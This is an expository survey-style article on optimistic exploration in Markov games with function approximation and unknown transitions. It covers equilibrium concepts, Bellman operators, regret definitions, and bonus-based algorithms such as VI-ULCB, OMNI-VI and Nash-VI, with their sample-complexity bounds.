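# Optimistic exploration in Markov games with general function approximation and unknown transitions

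## Markov games, equilibria and regret

In a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, players interact over several steps. At each step they act at the same time, and each collects a reward. Their joint action, usually together with chance, determines the situation they face next. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and Michael Littman brought it into machine learning in 1994. It covers board games, poker-like contests and groups of robots that share a workspace.

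Players who know the rules of a Markov game can compute good strategies without playing it. Players who do not know how their actions change the game's state must learn this by playing, and must choose which parts of the game to explore. A leading method is optimism, in which a player acts on the most favourable estimate consistent with the data. If the estimate is right, the player does well, and if it is wrong, the resulting play tends to produce data that correct it. When the game has too many states to estimate each one separately, the player chooses an estimate from a class of candidate functions. "Optimistic" has a different meaning in the gradient and mirror-descent methods that *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) reviews, where it refers to predicting the next loss.

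### The two-player zero-sum game

The simplest case has two players with opposed interests. They play $K$ episodes, each of which starts from a fixed state $s_1$ and lasts $H$ steps. At step $h$ both players see the state $s_h$. The max-player picks an action $a_h$ from a set $\mathcal A$ while the min-player picks $b_h$ from a set $\mathcal B$, and each then sees what the other did. The max-player wants the reward $r_h(s_h,a_h,b_h)$ to be large, and the min-player wants it to be small. The next state $s_{h+1}$ is drawn from the probability distribution $P_h(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h,b_h)$, where $P_h$ is called the transition kernel. The model reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, if there is only one player, and to a matrix game if there is only one state and one step.

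Papers scale rewards differently, which matters when comparing their bounds. Jin, Liu and Yu (2021), in *The Power of Exploiter*, assume that the total reward in an episode is at most 1. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, allow a reward of up to 1 at each step, so the total can reach $H$. An error of $\varepsilon$ on the first scale is an error of $H\varepsilon$ on the second, so a sample bound proportional to $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ on the first becomes $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ on the second.

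A Markov policy $\mu$ for the max-player assigns to each step and state a probability distribution over $\mathcal A$; a policy $\nu$ does the same for the min-player over $\mathcal B$. The value function is the reward that the two policies collect on average from step $h$ onward:

$$V_h^{\mu,\nu}(s)=\mathbb E_{\mu,\nu}\Big[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_t(s_t,a_t,b_t)\;\Big|\;s_h=s\Big].$$

The Q-function $Q_h^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b)$ is the same average when the first pair of actions is $(a,b)$ and the policies take over afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the two together, one step at a time:

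$$Q_h^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b)=r_h(s,a,b)+\mathbb E_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a,b)}\big[V_{h+1}^{\mu,\nu}(s')\big],\qquad V_h^{\mu,\nu}(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu_h(s),\,b\sim\nu_h(s)}\big[Q_h^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b)\big],$$

with $V_{H+1}^{\mu,\nu}=0$, since nothing remains to be won after the last step.

Fix the max-player's policy $\mu$. The min-player's best response is the policy that makes the value as small as possible, and $V_h^{\mu,\dagger}$ denotes the value that results. It is what $\mu$ guarantees in the worst case. Likewise $V_h^{\dagger,\nu}$ is the most that any max-player can get out of $\nu$. A pair $(\mu^\star,\nu^\star)$ is a Nash equilibrium when each policy is a best response to the other, and in a zero-sum game the order of optimisation then makes no difference:

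$$\max_\mu\min_\nu V_1^{\mu,\nu}(s_1)=V_1^\star(s_1)=\min_\nu\max_\mu V_1^{\mu,\nu}(s_1).$$

The number $V_1^\star(s_1)$ is the value of the game. A policy $\mu$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash policy if $V_1^{\mu,\dagger}(s_1)\ge V_1^\star(s_1)-\varepsilon$.

In matching pennies, both players show heads or tails, and the max-player earns 1 if the sides match and 0 otherwise. Tossing a fair coin earns 1/2 on average whatever the opponent does, and no policy guarantees more, so the value of the game is 1/2. "Always heads" earns 1 against an opponent who always shows heads, but the best response to it is "always tails", which reduces its payoff to 0.

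### More than two players

In a game with $n$ players, player $i$ has $A_i$ actions and its own reward function $r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf a)$, where $\mathbf a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ is the joint action. The reward functions can be related in any way, so the model covers both cooperation and conflict. There are $A_1A_2\cdots A_n$ joint actions, which is ten billion for ten players with ten actions each.

A joint policy $\pi$ may correlate the players' actions through shared randomness. If each player randomizes independently, $\pi$ is a product policy. Write $V_i^{\pi}$ for player $i$'s expected reward over the episode, $\pi_{-i}$ for the other players' policies, and $V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}$ for the highest expected reward player $i$ can get by switching to its own policy, which can't observe the shared randomness, while the others follow $\pi_{-i}$. When the other players' policies are Markov, player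 $i$ faces a Markov decision process. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) notes that some Markov policy is then a best response, even among policies that depend on the whole history.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, define the three usual equilibria on this basis:

- A Nash equilibrium is a product policy with $V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}\le V_i^{\pi}$ for every player $i$.
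- A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) satisfies the same inequality, but $\pi$ may be any joint policy, correlated or not.
- A correlated equilibrium (CE) is a joint policy that withstands a stronger kind of deviation, a strategy modification. The player first learns which action $\pi$ has picked for it and may then swap that action for another.

CCE and CE differ in when a player can consider deviating. In both, a mediator draws a joint strategy at random and privately tells each player what to do. In a CCE, no player gains by deciding to ignore the mediator before hearing its instruction. A CE also rules out gains from disobeying after hearing it. Every Nash equilibrium is a CE, and every CE is a CCE.

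The following payoff matrix comes from *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, 2026). Each cell lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's, and each player wants to choose a different action from the other.

| | Player 2 plays 0 | Player 2 plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays 0** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays 1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them one player takes 0 and the other takes 1, and both earn 1. In the third each player tosses their own fair coin, and both earn 1/2 on average because they collide half the time. Suppose instead that a mediator tosses a single fair coin to send the players to (0, 1) or (1, 0). Each player still picks each action half the time, but they never collide and both earn 1. This is a CCE but not a Nash equilibrium, since no pair of independent policies produces it. In general, let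 $p_{ab}$ be the probability of the cell $(a,b)$. Player 1 earns $p_{01}+p_{10}$ by following the mediator and $p_{01}+p_{11}$ by always playing 0, so this deviation doesn't help exactly when $p_{10}\ge p_{11}$. Checking the other deviations in the same way shows that a distribution is a CCE exactly when each of the two mismatched cells is at least as likely as each of the two matched ones.

CE and CCE coincide when each player has two actions, but they can differ when we add a third action, 2. Suppose that two players who both choose 2 earn 1 each, while a player who chooses 0 or 1 against an opponent's 2 earns 1.5 and the opponent earns 0. The mediator picks (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2) with probability 1/3 each. Players who follow the recommendations always earn 1. A player who commits in advance to 0 or 1 earns $(1+0+1.5)/3\approx 0.83$ on average, and one who commits to 2 earns 1/3, so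 this distribution is a CCE. It is not a CE, because a player who is told to play 2 knows that the opponent was too and can earn 1.5 by switching to 0.

In two-player zero-sum games, correlation does not change the value, so every CCE has payoff $V_1^\star$. The payoff is at least $V_1^\star$ because the max-player cannot gain by deviating, and some reply to any min-player policy earns at least that much. It is at most $V_1^\star$ by the same argument for the min-player. In games with general rewards, the choice of equilibrium matters much more, and many algorithms are designed to find a CCE because computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general.

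### Bellman operators

Finding the equilibrium of a known zero-sum game amounts to solving one matrix game per state, from the last step backwards. Take any candidate $f=(f_1,\dots,f_H)$ for the Q-function, with $f_{H+1}=0$. At a given state $s$, the numbers $f_h(s,a,b)$ form a payoff matrix, whose value is

$$V_{f,h}(s)=\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\;\mathbb E_{a\sim p,\,b\sim q}\big[f_h(s,a,b)\big],$$

where $p$ ranges over the probability distributions on the max-player's actions and $q$ over those on the min-player's. The maximising distributions $p$, one for each state and step, make up the policy $\mu_f$ that the candidate $f$ recommends to the max-player. The Nash Bellman operator uses the max-min value as the worth of the next state:

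$$\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}=r_h+P_hV_{f,h+1}.$$

Here $P_hV$ stands for the average of $V$ over the next state, as a function of the present state and the two actions.

The Q-function of the Nash equilibrium satisfies $Q_h^\star=\mathcal T_hQ_{h+1}^\star$ at every step, and no other candidate does. The Bellman residual of a candidate $f$ is the difference $f_h-\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}$. It measures how inconsistent $f$ is from one step to the next, so a learner can test $f$ without knowing $Q^\star$.

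A second operator evaluates a fixed max-player policy $\mu$ against its best response. It replaces the max-min by a minimum alone:

$$V_{f,h}^{\mu}(s)=\min_{q}\;\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu_h(s),\,b\sim q}\big[f_h(s,a,b)\big],\qquad \mathcal T_h^{\mu}f_{h+1}=r_h+P_hV_{f,h+1}^{\mu}.$$

The operator for a fixed max-player policy $\mu$ has fixed point $Q^{\mu,\dagger}$, the Q-function of $\mu$ against the strongest opponent. If an action pair always leads to a last round of matching pennies, the Nash operator assigns it a future value of 1/2, while the operator for a max-player who always shows heads assigns it 0.

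No analogue of $\mathcal T_h$ serves games with $n$ players and general rewards. Each player has a value function of its own, and different equilibria can pay differently, so no single optimal Q-function exists for the players to look for. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent RL*, therefore work with one operator for each player $i$ and joint policy $\pi$, which averages player $i$'s next-step value over the joint actions that $\pi$ takes:

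$$(\mathcal T_h^{(i),\pi}f_{h+1})(s,\mathbf a)=r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf a)+\mathbb E_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,\mathbf a)}\,\mathbb E_{\mathbf a'\sim\pi_{h+1}(\cdot\mid s')}\big[f_{h+1}(s',\mathbf a')\big].$$

### What unknown transitions add

Each of these operators contains an expectation over the next state, which a player who does not know $P_h$ has to estimate from observed transitions. Unknown rewards are less difficult to handle because a reward is a single number for each state and joint action, whereas the kernel assigns each such pair a distribution over states. Much of the theory takes the rewards as known, and Chen and colleagues remark that dropping this assumption adds only minor technical complications.

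How hard estimation is depends on where the data come from, and Chen and colleagues distinguish three sources. With a simulator, the learner can choose any state and action and sample what follows, so it does not have to work out how to reach a state. With a fixed dataset, it has only a record of earlier play and cannot collect the data that the record lacks. In the online setting, it must play the game and sees only the states its play reaches. It does not know in advance which states are reachable or how to reach them, and its samples are not independent because each new policy depends on past observations.

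Random play explores poorly. Suppose the players can reach a state only by choosing the one correct joint action out of two at each of twenty steps. Uniformly random play reaches that state about once in a million episodes, so if the state carries a large reward, the learner will most likely never find it.

The coverage problem is worse in games, because showing that $\mu$ is hard to exploit requires data about the states to which an exploiting opponent would steer, and two players who follow their equilibrium policies may never reach those states. Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, treat games whose true transitions may differ somewhat from those that generate the data. When they collect data, one side occasionally plays a response to the other instead of its own target policy, to cover deviations that the target pair may not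 visit. Even with a simulator, data-efficient learning in Markov games frequently requires sampling that adapts to what the players have learned, whereas in Markov decision processes it is often enough to spread the samples almost evenly over states and actions.

### Function classes in place of tables

If a game has few states, the learner can keep a table with one entry for every step, state and joint action. With many states the table fails, however the learner fills it in. Jin and colleagues quote a lower bound of order $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for learning any of the three equilibria to accuracy $\varepsilon$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the largest number of actions any one player has. If a state consists of a hundred yes-or-no features, $S$ is about $10^{30}$. When nothing connects the states, what the learner finds out in one doesn't help it in the others.

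A function class lets the learner generalize across states. In the value-based approach, the learner receives a class $\mathcal F=\mathcal F_1\times\dots\times\mathcal F_H$ of candidate Q-functions. A common example is the linear class, in which $f_h(s,a,b)=\phi_h(s,a,b)^\top\theta_h$, where $\phi_h$ is a known vector of $d$ features and $\theta_h$ is an unknown weight vector. Learning about one state then changes the estimate at every state with similar features. In the model-based approach, the candidates are transition kernels, and the learner can compute the value of any policy under each kernel by planning in the corresponding game.

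The size of an infinite class enters the bounds through its covering number. An $\epsilon$-covering of $\mathcal F$ is a subset such that every member of $\mathcal F$ lies within $\epsilon$ of some member of the subset, at all states, actions and steps; the covering number is the size of the smallest such subset. What counts is its logarithm. For linear functions with features of length at most 1 and weights of length at most $R$, the logarithm is at most about $d\log(1+2R/\epsilon)$ per step, however many states there are. For a table it grows in proportion to the number of entries. (For classes of models, Xiong and colleagues use a close relative, the bracketing number, which suits likelihoods better.)

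Two assumptions specify what it means for a function class to suit the game. Realizability requires the class to contain the relevant true Q-functions. In the two-player setting of *The Power of Exploiter*, $\mathcal F$ must contain $Q^\star$ and, for each candidate $f$, the Q-function $Q^{\mu_f,\dagger}$ of the policy $\mu_f$ against its best response. The second requirement has no counterpart in a Markov decision process. It is needed because the learner must estimate how exploitable its current policy is, as well as the equilibrium value.

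Completeness requires that, for all candidates $f$ and $f'$, the functions $\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}$ and $\mathcal T_h^{\mu_f}f'_{h+1}$ belong to $\mathcal G_h$, where $\mathcal G$ is a second function class that may be the same as $\mathcal F$. The learner can then use regression to estimate the step-$h$ values implied by a candidate's function at step $h+1$. Completeness is a more awkward assumption than realizability, because adding functions to $\mathcal F$ cannot break realizability of $Q^\star$, but each new function brings new images under the operators that $\mathcal G$ must also contain. Tabular classes satisfy both assumptions trivially. A linear class satisfies completeness if the rewards and the transition kernel are also linear in the features, because the image of any function is then linear, but linear Q-functions alone do not ensure completeness.

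Model-based classes need only realizability, meaning that the class contains the true kernel. They need no separate closure condition, because planning inside a model yields values that already satisfy that model's own Bellman equation. However, a model has to get the whole distribution of the next state right, including details that do not affect anyone's reward. The gap between value-based and model-based requirements is wider for $n$ players. The value-based version of Xiong and colleagues requires the class to contain every player's Q-function for every pure joint policy (the basic policies among which the players may randomise), and to be closed under all the corresponding operators. Their model-based version still requires only that the class contain the true kernel.

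### Two kinds of regret

Regret adds up what a learner loses over $K$ episodes while it is still learning. In a zero-sum game the loss can mean two things. Let $\mu^k$ be the max-player's policy in episode $k$ and $\nu^k$ the min-player's. The exploitability regret compares the value of the game with what $\mu^k$ earns against its best response, and the value regret compares it with what $\mu^k$ earns against the opponent actually faced:

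$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{expl}}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[V_1^\star(s_1)-V_1^{\mu^k,\dagger}(s_1)\Big],\qquad \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{val}}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[V_1^\star(s_1)-V_1^{\mu^k,\nu^k}(s_1)\Big].$$

A best-responding opponent minimizes the max-player's value, so value regret never exceeds exploitability regret. The gap can be large, as in matching pennies when both players show heads in every episode. The max-player earns 1 per episode and the game value is 1/2, so its value regret is $-K/2$. Its exploitability regret is $+K/2$, because an opponent who showed tails would have reduced its payoff to 0.

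Exploitability regret suits self-play, where one algorithm controls both players and the goal is a policy that performs well against any opponent. Value regret suits a learner facing an opponent it does not control, who may be too weak to expose the learner's mistakes. It is a weak benchmark because it compares the learner only with the value of the game, even when the opponent plays badly and the learner could earn more. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) proves value-regret bounds for linear games and lists competing with the best response to a weak opponent as a goal for future work. External regret and policy regret are two ways to formalize such a goal. In self-play with $n$ players, regret is usually the sum, over episodes and players, of what each player could have gained by deviating, $V_i^{\dagger,\pi^k_{-i}}-V_i^{\pi^k}$.

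### From regret to sample complexity

Most of the theory aims at regret that grows like $\sqrt K$. Suppose an algorithm guarantees $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{expl}}(K)\le C\sqrt K$, where $C$ depends on the game and the function class but not on $K$ (logarithms aside). Dividing by $K$ gives an average shortfall per episode of at most $C/\sqrt K$, and this falls below $\varepsilon$ once

$$K\ge\frac{C^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

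With $C=10$, an accuracy of 0.1 takes 10,000 episodes, and halving the error takes four times as many.

The average is over $K$ policies, but the user normally wants one. Chen and colleagues pick one of the $K$ policies uniformly at random. Its expected shortfall is $C/\sqrt K$, and because no shortfall is negative, Markov's inequality bounds the actual shortfall by $C/(\delta\sqrt K)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. In a zero-sum game, the max-player can avoid the factor $1/\delta$ by secretly drawing one of its $K$ past policies at the start of each new episode. An opponent who must prepare a single reply to the whole mixture does no better than one who could reply to each policy separately, so the mixture's shortfall is at most the average.

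For two-player self-play with general function classes, *The Power of Exploiter* proves regret of order $H\sqrt{dK\beta}$ over $K$ episodes, where $d$ measures the complexity of the class and $\beta$ is essentially the logarithm of the sizes of $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$. Converting this regret bound to a sample bound gives about $H^2d\beta/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$, with no dependence on the number of states. If the classes fit the game only up to errors $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{real}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{comp}}$, the guaranteed accuracy levels off at about $H\sqrt d\,(\varepsilon_{\mathrm{real}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{comp}})$, regardless of the number of episodes.

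This yields a good policy for the max-player, and a second run with the roles exchanged yields one for the min-player. If each policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the game's value in the worst case, neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating from the pair. Low value regret does not guarantee this, because its terms can be negative and cancel one another, and even when every term is zero, both policies may be flawed. Zhou and Wei give this warning about their own bound, which compares the game's value with what the two learned policies earn against each other. Sublinear regret of this kind does not certify an approximate Nash equilibrium, which would require bounding both players' gains from deviating.

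## Optimism with exploration bonuses, and where it stops working

### The argument for one learner

Take a single learner in an unknown Markov decision process with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Its past episodes give it an empirical kernel $\widehat P_h$, made of the observed frequencies of next states, and a count $N_h(s,a)$ of how often it has tried action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. Before each episode it works backwards from the last step:

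$$\overline Q_h(s,a)=\min\big\{r_h(s,a)+(\widehat P_h\overline V_{h+1})(s,a)+b_h(s,a),\;H\big\},\qquad \overline V_h(s)=\max_a\overline Q_h(s,a).$$

The algorithm then plays the action with the highest $\overline Q_h$. The bonus $b_h(s,a)$ is large enough to cover the error from using $\widehat P_h$ in place of $P_h$, so by induction from the last step, $\overline Q_h$ is at least $Q_h^\star$ at every state and action. This property is called pointwise optimism.

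Write $\pi^k$ for the policy in episode $k$, and mark that episode's estimates with the same superscript. The regret bound takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}\sum_{k}\big[V_1^\star-V_1^{\pi^k}\big](s_1)&\le\sum_{k}\big[\overline V_1^k-V_1^{\pi^k}\big](s_1)\\&=\sum_{k}\mathbb E_{\pi^k}\sum_{h}\big[\overline Q_h^k-r_h-P_h\overline V_{h+1}^k\big](s_h,a_h)\\&\le 2\sum_{k}\mathbb E_{\pi^k}\sum_{h}b_h^k(s_h,a_h).\end{aligned}$$

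The first line follows from optimism. The equality unrolls the estimate one step at a time, which works because $\overline V^k$ is the estimated value of the actions that $\pi^k$ takes. In the last line, each bracket is at most the sum of two bonuses, one that the learner added and one that bounds its estimation error. The bound therefore depends only on the bonuses along the path played, not on the unknown $V^\star$. An episode can lose much only if these bonuses are large, which happens when the learner visits state-action pairs it has rarely tried, and the visits shrink the bonuses for those pairs.

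Chen and colleagues work out how fast the sum grows. The simplest bonus is about $H/\sqrt{N_h(s,a)}$. Each visit to a pair raises its count by one, so the sum of $1/N$ over all visits is at most about $2SAH\log_2K$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives regret of order $\sqrt{H^4SAK}$. A finer bonus replaces the range $H$ with the estimated standard deviation of the next state's value. Any one of the $H$ steps could have a variance of order $H^2$, but the variances along an episode add up to at most $H^2$ on average, so the regret falls to order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The guarantee reaches this rate only after about $S^3AH^3$ episodes, which is $10^{10}$ for 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps.

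### Upper and lower estimates in zero-sum games

The unrolling step fails in a zero-sum game because unrolling $\overline V_1^k-V_1^{\mu^k,\dagger}$ follows the paths that arise when the opponent plays a best response to $\mu^k$, and the players may never have taken those paths.

Optimistic algorithms for games go back at least to R-max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), but its guarantee uses a weaker notion of regret that does not yield a Nash equilibrium. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) studies games that never restart, in which the players care about their average reward. Its algorithm, UCSG, builds on a single-learner algorithm that keeps a set of plausible transition kernels and plans with the most favourable one. UCSG achieves sublinear regret against an arbitrary opponent, and *A Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Unknown Zero-sum Stochastic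 Games* (2021) describes it as the only earlier algorithm for that setting. If the opponent plays an optimistic best response, UCSG also finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal max-min policy using a number of samples polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. The regret bound depends on the game's diameter, which is related to how readily play mixes among the states. The analysis assumes that each player can reach every state whatever fixed strategy the other follows, which removes much of the difficulty of exploration.

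Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the reachability assumption. Their algorithm, VI-ULCB, keeps two Q-estimates for every state and joint action, one above the truth and one below:

$$\overline Q_h=r_h+\widehat P_h\overline V_{h+1}+b_h,\qquad \underline Q_h=r_h+\widehat P_h\underline V_{h+1}-b_h,$$

each clipped to the range of possible values. The max-player is optimistic when it trusts $\overline Q$, and the min-player when it trusts $\underline Q$. What remains is to turn the two tables at each state into one joint choice of actions and two state values.

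The obvious method, in which the max-player solves a zero-sum game on $\overline Q$ and the min-player solves another on $\underline Q$, does not give valid bounds, as *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* explains. The game below, which has one state and one step, illustrates the failure. Each cell lists the lower estimate first and the upper estimate second.

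| | Min-player plays left | Min-player plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Max-player plays top** | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Max-player plays bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the true payoffs on the left are 0.5 for top and 1 for bottom. Under the upper estimates, the max-player's safest choice is top, which guarantees 0.5. Under the lower estimates, the min-player's safest choice is left, which concedes at most 0.4. They play (top, left), learn that it pays 0.5, and keep playing it forever. The gap between the two estimates at that cell shrinks to zero, which wrongly suggests an equilibrium. The max-player could earn 1, twice the value of the game, by switching to bottom against left, but the players never try (bottom, left).

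The players have to coordinate, which they can do by treating the two tables as a single game in which the max-player tries to maximise $\overline Q$ and the min-player tries to minimise $\underline Q$. This game is not zero-sum, even though the original game is, because the tables differ. VI-ULCB computes a Nash equilibrium of it at every state, which gives valid bounds, but finding one is PPAD-complete and so probably intractable. OMNI-VI, from Xie and co-authors' paper on correlated equilibrium, instead computes a CCE, which linear programming can find in polynomial time.

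A CCE is enough because the argument needs only its two defining inequalities. Let $\pi_h$ be a CCE of the two tables at state $s$, let $\mu_h$ and $\nu_h$ be each player's share of it taken separately, and set $\overline V_h(s)=\mathbb E_{\pi_h}\overline Q_h$ and $\underline V_h(s)=\mathbb E_{\pi_h}\underline Q_h$. Then

$$\overline V_h(s)\;\ge\;\max_a\mathbb E_{b\sim\nu_h}\big[\overline Q_h(s,a,b)\big]\;\ge\;V_h^{\dagger,\nu}(s).$$

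The first inequality holds because the max-player cannot gain by deviating, and the second because $\overline Q$ is an overestimate. The same reasoning for the min-player gives $\underline V_h(s)\le V_h^{\mu,\dagger}(s)$. The two players' combined exploitability, $V_1^{\dagger,\nu}-V_1^{\mu,\dagger}$, is therefore at most $\overline V_1-\underline V_1$. Since $\overline V_1$ and $\underline V_1$ are both averages over the joint policy the players follow, their difference unrolls into bonuses along the path played, as with a single learner. In the table above, every CCE puts a probability of at least one half on (bottom, left), so the players soon discover that its payoff is 1.

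The players need shared randomness to play a CCE while they learn. The final policies are the marginals $\mu$ and $\nu$, which the players can play independently.

### Smaller bonuses: Nash-VI

*A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) keeps this scheme but reduces the bonuses. After $t$ visits, VI-ULCB needs a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{S/t}$ because the bonus must cover errors in $\widehat P_h$ for every value function that might arise at the next step. A single learner can avoid the factor $S$ by using $V^\star$ as the comparison, since $V^\star$ does not depend on the data. But in a game, the estimates must also bound the value of the current policies against their best responses, and those policies change every episode.

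Nash-VI, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, adds a second bonus,

$$\gamma_h=\frac cH\,\widehat P_h\big(\overline V_{h+1}-\underline V_{h+1}\big),$$

where $c$ is a constant. Both $V^\star$ and the best-response values lie between $\underline V$ and $\overline V$, so a multiple of the gap can cover the difference between them. The main bonus then has to cover only errors about the fixed function $V^\star$, and it shrinks to order $\sqrt{1/t}$. The extra term widens the gap by a factor of about $1+2c/H$ at each step, which compounds to at most the constant $e^{2c}$ over $H$ steps.

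The table below gives the number of episodes each method needs to reach a combined exploitability of at most $\varepsilon$. It leaves out constants, logarithms and terms that matter only when $\varepsilon$ is large. The two players have $A$ and $B$ actions, and the reward at each step is at most 1.

| Algorithm | Solution at each state | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| VI-ULCB | Nash equilibrium | $H^4S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ |
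| OMNI-VI, applied to a table | CCE | $H^4S^3A^3B^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Nash-VI, range-based bonus | CCE | $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Nash-VI, variance-based bonus | CCE | $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ |

The last row corresponds to regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SABK}$ for the two players together. Any algorithm needs at least about $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, so Nash-VI's bound differs from this lower bound only in having a factor of $AB$ instead of $A+B$. With 10 actions each, $AB$ is 100 and $A+B$ is 20.

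Nash-VI returns the policies from the episode with the smallest gap $\overline V_1-\underline V_1$ at the initial state. The learner computes this gap from its own data, so it also gets a bound, valid with high probability, on how exploitable those policies are.

Bonuses can also guide exploration when there are no rewards. In VI-Zero, a variant by Liu and colleagues, the players cooperate to maximise the sum of the bonuses, so they seek out whatever they know least about. After about $H^4SAB\log N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the estimated kernel is good enough to solve the game for any $N$ reward functions fixed in advance. Because the players ignore reward while exploring, they have no regret guarantee.

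### Linear features

OMNI-VI works without a table of states. It assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features, $r_h=\phi^\top\theta_h$ and $P_h(\cdot\mid s,a,b)=\phi(s,a,b)^\top\mu_h(\cdot)$, where $\mu_h$ here denotes a vector of $d$ unknown measures over states. The algorithm fits the weights of each Q-estimate by regularised least squares, with the observed reward plus $\overline V_{h+1}$ or $\underline V_{h+1}$ at the observed next state as its target. The bonus becomes

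$$b_h(s,a,b)=\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi},\qquad \Lambda_h=I+\sum_{\text{past episodes}}\phi\,\phi^\top,$$

with $\beta$ of order $dH$. The matrix $\Lambda_h$ records how much data the learner has in each direction of feature space. In a table, each state and joint action has a feature of its own, and the bonus reduces to $\beta/\sqrt{1+N_h(s,a,b)}$. With general features, a visit to one state also shrinks the bonus at every state whose features point in a similar direction. The sum of the two players' exploitability over $K$ episodes is at most of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, however many states there are.

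Using a CCE complicates the proof. The regression targets depend on $\overline V_{h+1}$, which the algorithm computed from the same data, so the error bound has to hold for every $\overline V_{h+1}$ the algorithm could have computed. The usual way to prove this is to check a finite covering of the possible value functions. A covering of the Q-estimates is easy to build, but it does not give a covering of the state values, because two matrix games with almost identical payoffs can have CCE values that differ by 1. However, a CCE of one game is an approximate CCE of any game with nearby payoffs. OMNI-VI therefore rounds its two Q-estimates to a fine grid and solves the rounded game, which can take only finitely many forms. The OMNI-VI paper leaves open whether a better proof could avoid the rounding.

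### Robust and risk-averse games

*Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (Zheng and Lin, 2025) extends linear bonus methods to players who train in one environment and will play in another. The training kernel is a mixture of $d$ unknown distributions, weighted by the features. Player $i$ judges a joint policy by its worst result when each of these distributions can shift by up to $\sigma_i$ in total variation, which measures how much probability has moved. Rewards are general, and the goal is a robust CCE.

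Exploration alone cannot solve this problem. Zheng and Lin construct two games with two players and a common level $\sigma$, and show that every algorithm has expected regret of order at least $\sigma HK$ on one of them. This bound is linear in $K$, so the average regret does not vanish as $K$ grows. The worst-case environment can move probability to states that the players never reach in the training environment. No bonus can lead the players to those states, so they can only guess their values. A learner with a simulator does not have this difficulty.

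The lower bound does not apply if, at every step and for every player and policy, some state has robust value zero and the initial state is not one of these states. The worst shift then moves probability to a state whose value the learner already knows, so the learner only has to estimate quantities for states that the training environment reaches. A game with an absorbing "fail" state, where a player who has lost collects nothing more, has this property. Zheng and Lin point out that adding a fail state to any game leaves its ordinary values unchanged. But it changes the robust problem, because the worst case now includes a sudden jump to failure.

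Their algorithm, DR-CCE-LSI, estimates the worst case separately for each of the $d$ component distributions, so its bonus is a sum of $d$ terms, one for each feature coordinate. This sum need not shrink. If every observed feature vector is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, the learner gets ever better at predicting the average of two components and learns nothing about either one alone. Zheng and Lin give an example with three states, two actions and two steps in which the total bonus grows linearly in $K$. They rule this out with further conditions: the feature map must not collapse onto fewer dimensions, any $d$ independent feature vectors must be independent by a fixed margin, and the transition distributions must have densities. The regret is then at most of order

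$$dH\min\Big\{H,\frac1{\min_i\sigma_i}\Big\}\sqrt K.$$

The smallest $\sigma_i$, which belongs to the least cautious player, determines the bound for every player. Taken literally, the density condition rules out a fail state that is a single point, so a game that meets all the conditions would need a region of fail states.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz et al., 2026) changes the stage game instead. An earlier linear method for general rewards, NQOVI, solves for a Nash equilibrium at every state. Computing this equilibrium is intractable, and the solution can change discontinuously. Suppose two players both earn 1 if they meet at the first of two places, $\alpha$ if they meet at the second, and nothing otherwise. A rule that selects the better meeting place switches between them as $\alpha$ passes 1, so an arbitrarily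 small estimation error can reverse the policy.

Their algorithm, RQRE-OVI, uses an equilibrium between players who are risk-averse and who choose better actions more often without always choosing the best. When the smoothing and risk penalties are strong enough, this equilibrium is unique, and a change in the estimated payoffs moves the policies by at most a constant times its size. The regret, measured in the players' smoothed and risk-adjusted values, is at most of order

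$$L\,M\sqrt{d^3H^3K}+KH\cdot(\text{approximation errors}),\qquad M=H\Big(1+\frac{\log A_{\max}}{\eta}\Big).$$

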